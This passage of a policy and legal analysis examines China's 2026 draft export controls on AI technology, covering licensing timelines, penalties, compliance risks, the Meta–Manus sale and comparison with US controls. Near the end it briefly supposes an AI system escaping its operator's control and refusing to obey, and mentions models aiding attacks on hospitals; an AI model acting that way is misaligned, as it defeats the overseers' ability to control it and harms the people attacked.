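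Companies used to interim registration could get this order wrong. They can register after signing a contract, as long as they have not yet exported anything, but a company that waited until then to apply for a licence would be months late.

After signing, the exporter submits the letter of intent, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical documents it will hand over, and proof of the parties' legal status. Officials then have 15 working days to decide. A China Economic Review guide from when the ministry was called Moftec gives the same figure for exports.

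The two limits add up to 45 working days, or nine weeks if there are no public holidays. But as Foley points out, the 30 days don't begin until the application is in order. Suppose officials ask for missing test results on day 20 and the company needs ten working days to produce them. The first review could then end on day 60. With the second review, official procedure would take 75 working days, or 15 weeks, plus the time the company needs to agree terms with the buyer.

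The product changes every few months, so the company might develop a better version during the fifteen weeks it waits for officials to decide. Under the Regulations, the parties have to apply again if they change the main terms of a licensed contract, and an update that isn't on the list of technical documents could count as such a change. An exporter that plans regular updates should describe them in its first application.

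刘红梅, one of the Dacheng lawyers 玉渊谭天 interviewed, said companies could apply for licences for restricted technology without disrupting their existing overseas plans. That is plausible for a company that mostly sells access through an API, but less so for one that installs unpublished models on customers' servers, because its foreign competitors can sign a contract and deliver in the time it takes the company to get a letter of intent.

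### Penalties

Under the Regulations, a company that exports a restricted technology without a licence, or exports a prohibited one at all, can lose everything it earned from the deal, even if the violation is not a crime. It can also have to pay a fine of one to five times that amount. For a company that has a licence but goes beyond its terms, the maximum fine is three times its earnings. The ministry can also withdraw the company's permission to trade.

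Serious cases can lead to prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. Illegal business operations carry up to five years in prison, or more in especially serious cases.

A fine based on earnings is a weak deterrent when a company gives its technology away, because even five times its earnings would be zero. This is true whether the company published a model's weights or gave them to its own subsidiary free of charge. The Foreign Trade Law used to provide a fallback fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for cases with little or no illegal income, which a large AI company would hardly notice. That version of the law also allowed the authorities to ban an offender from the relevant trade for one to three years.

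The revised law took effect on 1 March 2026 and expands the authorities' enforcement powers, according to a guide from the legal directory Global Law Experts, so exporters should check whether the older amounts still apply.

The October announcement sets no penalty for failing to register. The ministry might be able to use its general powers under the revised law, but it has not explained how it would treat a company that registers late or not at all.

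### Where companies are likely to go wrong

The Regulations define technology exports much more broadly than sales. In the English text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the definition covers transfers of know-how and transfers "through technical services and other means". A company can therefore export technology without a sales contract and without its legal department knowing.

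Shared code repositories are the most obvious danger. Suppose a Shanghai company keeps all its code in one repository, and 12 engineers at its Singapore subsidiary have full access. One of them downloads the training code for a model with more than two trillion parameters. The subsidiary is a foreign company, so if it uses the code in its own work, it is in effect using Chinese technology under an unwritten licence. The company could avoid this by keeping listed technology in a separate repository, blocking downloads from abroad and recording who has access.

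The rules are less clear if the company stores the code on an American hosting service and only its staff in China can open it. The code has left China, but no foreign party has received the right to use it, so none of the named registration triggers seems to apply. Officials might still treat the upload as a transfer out of China under the final catalogue. A company could avoid the question by using a server in China.

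Staff abroad raise a similar problem. An employee who takes a laptop to a conference in Paris is still working for the Chinese company, but if the same employee spends a month showing a customer's engineers how to restart a training run across 10,000 cards, the customer may acquire restricted know-how without receiving any files. Video calls can have the same effect. A support contract should state what the engineers may explain, including whether they may teach the customer how to build a system or only help operate it.

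Changes of control are easy to miss because the technology doesn't have to move. Suppose a foreign fund owns 30% of a Shenzhen chip designer and buys another 25%. The company now has a foreign controller and has to register. A shareholders' agreement that gives the fund most of the votes could have the same result without a share sale. Lawyers handling a financing round therefore need to know before closing which of the company's technologies are on the list.

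A restructuring can also come under the outbound investment rules. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* notes that liability under those rules comes on top of penalties under other laws, including the Export Control Law and the Data Security Law. A founder who moves a company offshore without checking the export control and outbound investment rules could face a separate case under each for the same transaction.

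### The draft's status in December 2026

The ministries had not issued a final catalogue by early December 2026, about three weeks after comments closed on 15 November. They were also not known to have published a summary of the comments, a revised threshold or operating guidance for exporters. The October draft was therefore still the latest version, and interim registration still applied.

Earlier revisions took much longer than three weeks. The ministries took almost a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022, and a little over six months to finish the battery and gallium changes they proposed in January 2025. At the same pace, the final version of this draft would appear between late April and early October 2027. The ministries could move faster this time, since they consulted the main companies before publishing the draft.

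Exporters may get no transition period. The July 2025 changes took effect on the day the ministries published them. If the new controls do too, a company that has registered a transfer but not completed it could need a licence or find the transfer banned. The announcement doesn't say whether an earlier registration would protect the transfer. Contracts with deliveries in 2027 should therefore make each delivery conditional on any licence it needs, and should settle who bears the loss if officials refuse one.

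## Whether the controls fit their stated purposes

The draft would give Chinese officials an early say when a foreign company tries to acquire Chinese AI technology. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because foreigners could still use the largest Chinese models over the internet. Nor could it protect anything that Chinese laboratories have already published. These gaps matter less if, as several analysts believe, the draft mainly aims to keep valuable know-how in China and gain leverage over other governments.

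### The ministry's reasons

In the answers that 华尔街见闻 reprinted, the ministry's spokesperson says the AI entries are meant to keep the technology safe and under human control, and to encourage open source and international cooperation. The spokesperson also says the revision should guard against technology getting out of control or spreading improperly.

The Chinese term 失控 ("loss of control") can mean that an AI system stops obeying its operators, or that a dangerous tool reaches people who should not have it. An export licence can help keep a tool away from a dangerous buyer, but it does little to make an AI system obey its operators.

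The spokesperson says the revision is routine and "does not target any specific country, region or entity", as translated in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). That is formally correct, but members of the World AI Cooperation Organization have been promised easier exports, so a buyer's country could still affect how easily the buyer gets the technology.

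The ministry also argues that all major economies control exports of this kind. Cui Fan, a trade professor, told Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea regularly do so. This is a fair defence of having a catalogue, but it doesn't show that these particular entries prevent misuse.

### Leverage and keeping technology at home

A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne describes the draft as Beijing's latest attempt to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security and to competition with Washington. 荣 calls the listed technologies "core national assets" and the list a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the draft could be a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI, robotics and telecommunications.

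All three infer the motive without quoting an official who states it. The contents of the list are better evidence. Of the 15 AI technologies that officials or the press have identified, seven concern chips or computing clusters. A method for restarting a training run after a card fails seems hard for a criminal to misuse, but China has an obvious reason to keep it to itself. A hostile government could use a well-run cluster to train dangerous models, but the draft would let Chinese companies sell that government the finished cards. The ministry's explanation fits malicious code, vulnerability discovery and voice recognition much better.

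The timing is weaker evidence. After President Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods and start talks on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The draft came out the following month and could have been meant to strengthen China's position in those talks. But officials had been working on it since the first half of the year, so the visit can't have been the original reason for it.

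### The Manus sale

Meta's purchase of the AI agent company Manus showed Chinese officials that an American company could acquire a product first developed in Beijing without clearly violating any entry in the export control catalogue.

Manus doesn't train its own language model. Its agent runs on Western models (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Much of the company's value therefore lay in the software around the models and in the people who wrote it.

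Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal study of the case, traces the company's history. The founder, Xiao Hong, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly built the early version of Manus. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed around 2023. Manus released the agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark.

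According to Crellin, the company's move to Singapore that July let it avoid both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese restrictions on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reports that Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" in Manus. The law firm O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the sale closed that month and that Meta had integrated Manus's operations before Beijing ruled on the deal.

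China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. But the 27 April order to undo the sale was made under a separate system for reviewing the security of foreign investment. The reviewing office gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. Meta said it had complied fully with the law. Beijing had reportedly stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026).

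Undoing the sale took months. On 11 August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be independent again and would delete the data some users had generated since the day of the sale, after giving them time to back it up. By 2 September, Manus was operating under its original founders again, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026). Returning shares and deleting files doesn't erase what Meta's engineers learned from Manus in those months.

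The old catalogue would have been a doubtful basis for blocking the sale. Its entry on AI interfaces covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and Chambers finds no public evidence that Manus's technology fell within it. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) still lists technology export among the probable reasons for the order, because Manus had developed its algorithms and its way of coordinating several models largely in China. This is Zhou's inference, since the order gives no reasons.

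### The consultations of July 2026

The Financial Times reported on 21 July that regulators led by the commerce ministry were consulting Chinese AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) summarises the report, which named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and said the talks were about limiting transfers abroad. Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) listed model weights, training data and chip designs as possible targets.

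The October draft covers all three, though it deals with data only by controlling models trained on it.

Reuters reported that officials at the July talks discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. That could have stopped foreigners from using hosted models, a use the draft does not restrict. If Reuters was right, the ministries considered the stricter option and then dropped or postponed it.

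The companies sell access, so they had good reason to argue against restricting it. The ministry says it took the main companies' views into account, but it has not published what they asked for.

### Stopping foreign takeovers

The draft is better suited to preventing another Manus sale than to any of its other possible aims. Changes of control already require registration, so officials would learn of a takeover before it happened rather than after the buyer had merged the two companies.

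The catalogue would also make it easier for a buyer to predict whether a purchase will face restrictions. In a security review, officials look at where a company's technology, people and data come from, and Chambers points out that nobody can say in advance how strong the Chinese connection has to be. A buyer can at least compare an agent with the figures in the draft, however loosely the ministries have defined them. The licence procedure is also nominally shorter, at up to 45 working days. The three stages of a full security review add up to 105, and officials can extend the last one, though a sensitive purchase might still need both a licence and a review.

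The Manus case also shows how a founder could make it unclear whether the controls apply. The Singapore company existed before the agent's release. If it had owned the code from the start and paid engineers in Beijing to write it, the sale to Meta would have replaced one foreign owner with another. Officials could answer that a Chinese founder really controlled the technology. They could also treat each delivery of code from Beijing to Singapore as an export. The draft's public explanation doesn't make clear which view the ministries would take.

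Supporters can point to other laws for cases like this, including the outbound investment rules. The security review could still stop an offshore sale, as it did in April.

This protection can also make Chinese AI start-ups less valuable. Zhou warns founders that they can no longer count on selling a sensitive AI company to a foreign buyer at a high price. If investors give a start-up a 30% chance of a $2 billion foreign sale and expect it to fetch $1 billion in China otherwise, its expected price is $1.3 billion. That falls to $1 billion if a foreign sale becomes impossible. Investors would then pay less for a stake, and an ambitious founder would have more reason to leave China before building anything that meets the thresholds.

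Chambers gives the opposing argument that start-ups in China benefit from plentiful data, relatively cheap engineers, good infrastructure and cheap electricity. The state can therefore reasonably object, on this view, when a team uses these to build a product and then moves abroad to sell it to a large American company.

### Preventing misuse and loss of control

Suppose a criminal group outside China wants an AI model to help it break into hospitals' computer systems. Under the draft, it could not buy a Chinese malware generator, and Baidu would need a licence to send it a copy of ERNIE 5.0. But the group could open an account and use ERNIE on Baidu's servers. The catalogue would not require Baidu to check who the group was or what it was using the model for.

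The ministry's answer is that the technology never leaves China, but the hospital would suffer the same damage either way.

A better defence is that a company hosting a model can keep records, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but can do none of this once a customer has its own copy. A rule that steers foreign customers towards hosted services could reduce misuse if the companies watch for it. The draft doesn't require them to, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a service only for foreigners could fall outside them.

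Open releases are a bigger gap in the controls. Reuters reports that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing because it showed how much AI could help attackers, and that Chinese companies set out to build their own versions. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, already comes close to Mythos Preview on one test of exploitation. If Zhipu openly released a more capable successor that met the large-model thresholds, the ministry's promise of an automatic licence would apply, and nobody could supervise the model's use after its release.

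The ministry accepts this risk because openness is one of its stated purposes. It wants to support open-source development and argues that AI should contribute to shared prosperity. As a compromise, the draft bans specialised attack tools but treats general models lightly, even though they can do some of the same work. This is defensible because general models have many harmless uses, but it falls well short of the ministry's aim, quoted by Chan, of "ensuring that AI remains under human control".

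The published thresholds measure a model's size, training compute and rank, or an agent's speed and success rate. None measures whether the system follows instructions or its operator can shut it down. A company could run the same agent inside China without a licence, however unreliable it was. At most, the catalogue would limit the number of places abroad where a powerful but badly controlled system could run.

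The ministry relies on diplomacy here, and its spokesperson says China wants to work with other countries on the risks of proliferation and loss of control. China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. If an AI system escaped its operator's control, that channel would be more useful than a licence for the original export.

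### Protecting a technical lead

Three of the four leading Chinese models that 荣 compares have open versions, so the draft would protect only what their developers have kept private and what they build next.

China's share of the world's AI patents, about 60%, is a poor measure of how much secret technology it has left to protect, because patented inventions are published. Global Times presents the share as a sign of China's progress.

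The ministry's supporters argue convincingly for excluding published technology from the controls. Licensing cannot undo the release of a file that thousands of people have downloaded. If the draft covered public weights, a Chinese company would have to wait for permission to install its own model for a customer in Brazil, while an American competitor could install the same model immediately. Ren Qing, a partner at the Beijing firm Global Law Office, told China Daily that the draft covers only core, foundational and advanced technologies and should not unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries.

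It is unclear whether China has a lead to protect. Reuters puts Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of their Chinese rivals, partly because American controls limit China's access to chips. An American laboratory would probably learn something from Chinese methods for running models cheaply, but it doesn't need Chinese model weights to stay ahead. The draft controls would have more effect on companies in countries without comparable models.

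Openness may also help China gain influence. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times that China spent most of two years getting the world "hooked" on cheap, open models. However, open models give Beijing leverage only over future releases. Hosted services would give it more immediate leverage, because a provider can end them in a day, but the draft does not restrict them. If leverage is the aim, the draft is only a first step.

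### How the United States does it

American controls have mostly concerned hardware. Since 7 October 2022, the date Token Runner gives for the first rule on advanced chips for China, the United States has tried to keep China from getting the best AI chips. It also restricts the machines that make them.

| Measure | What it restricts | Whom it affects | Use over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Mainly China | Largely unrestricted until November 2026 |
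| American action against Anthropic, June 2026 | Two named models | Foreign nationals | Restricted |
| Chinese draft | Unpublished technology above set thresholds | Buyers in every country | Unrestricted |

For years, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but let them rent the chips in data centres outside China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes how a November 2026 rule closed this loophole. China's draft has a similar exemption for remote use. The US example suggests that such an exemption can last a long time and then end quickly, so it may not be permanent for foreign companies that depend on hosted Chinese models.

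The American controls have hurt Chinese developers. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research says they are delaying Chinese models, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. The Chinese draft is unlikely to have a similar effect on American laboratories, which don't rely on Chinese software or chip designs.

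Controls can also encourage the other side to find substitutes for the restricted technology. Rhodium Group estimates that strict American enforcement would raise the US lead in computing power from six times China's total to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be anywhere from five to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself. China's draft carries the same risk on a smaller scale, because a Gulf state that can't get the source code for its Chinese cluster may pay someone else to write a replacement.

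The closest American parallel to China's control on models came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic. Chan reports that the department asked the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), this forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

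The US approach covered hosted access, which makes it better suited than the Chinese draft to preventing misuse. But it also interrupted service for legitimate customers for 19 days, under a system with few published rules. The Chinese draft is more predictable because it gives companies numerical thresholds and a chance to comment, so they can plan ahead.

### Reactions to the draft

Chinese experts quoted in state media have supported the draft. Zhao Qiuyan, an engineer at the China Machinery Industry Information Institute, called the draft a step forward in balancing innovation and security. Cui Fan accused "certain countries" of restricting China's research while forcing it to transfer technology.

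Some of the support for the controls is openly commercial. Chen Gang, who chairs the solar manufacturer Aiko, told China Daily that they would move competition in the solar industry "from price to quality and value", despite some short-term adjustment for equipment makers. His argument is unrelated to the military uses of solar power that the ministry cites. A company that already has the technology may welcome a rule that makes it harder for foreign competitors to get it.

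Business advisers outside China have focused on the practical effects. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics pointed to the immediate duty to register but noted that in most cases export control doesn't mean a ban. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, expects registration to affect investments, intellectual property deals and corporate transactions, especially in biopharmaceuticals. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, sees the draft as part of a wider fragmentation in trade, investment and access to technology.

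Early coverage quoted analysts and lawyers more than foreign governments. According to China Money Network, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told The National that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might soon retaliate.

The November US rule followed within weeks, but it is weak evidence of retaliation. According to Rhodium Group, the rule came after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The scandal gave Washington a separate reason to act.

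Rhodium Group also thinks that fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to tighter controls. If so, China can benefit from being able to restrict exports without actually doing so. But China has much more leverage with rare earths, which American manufacturers need and can't easily buy elsewhere, than with AI software that American companies can largely do without.
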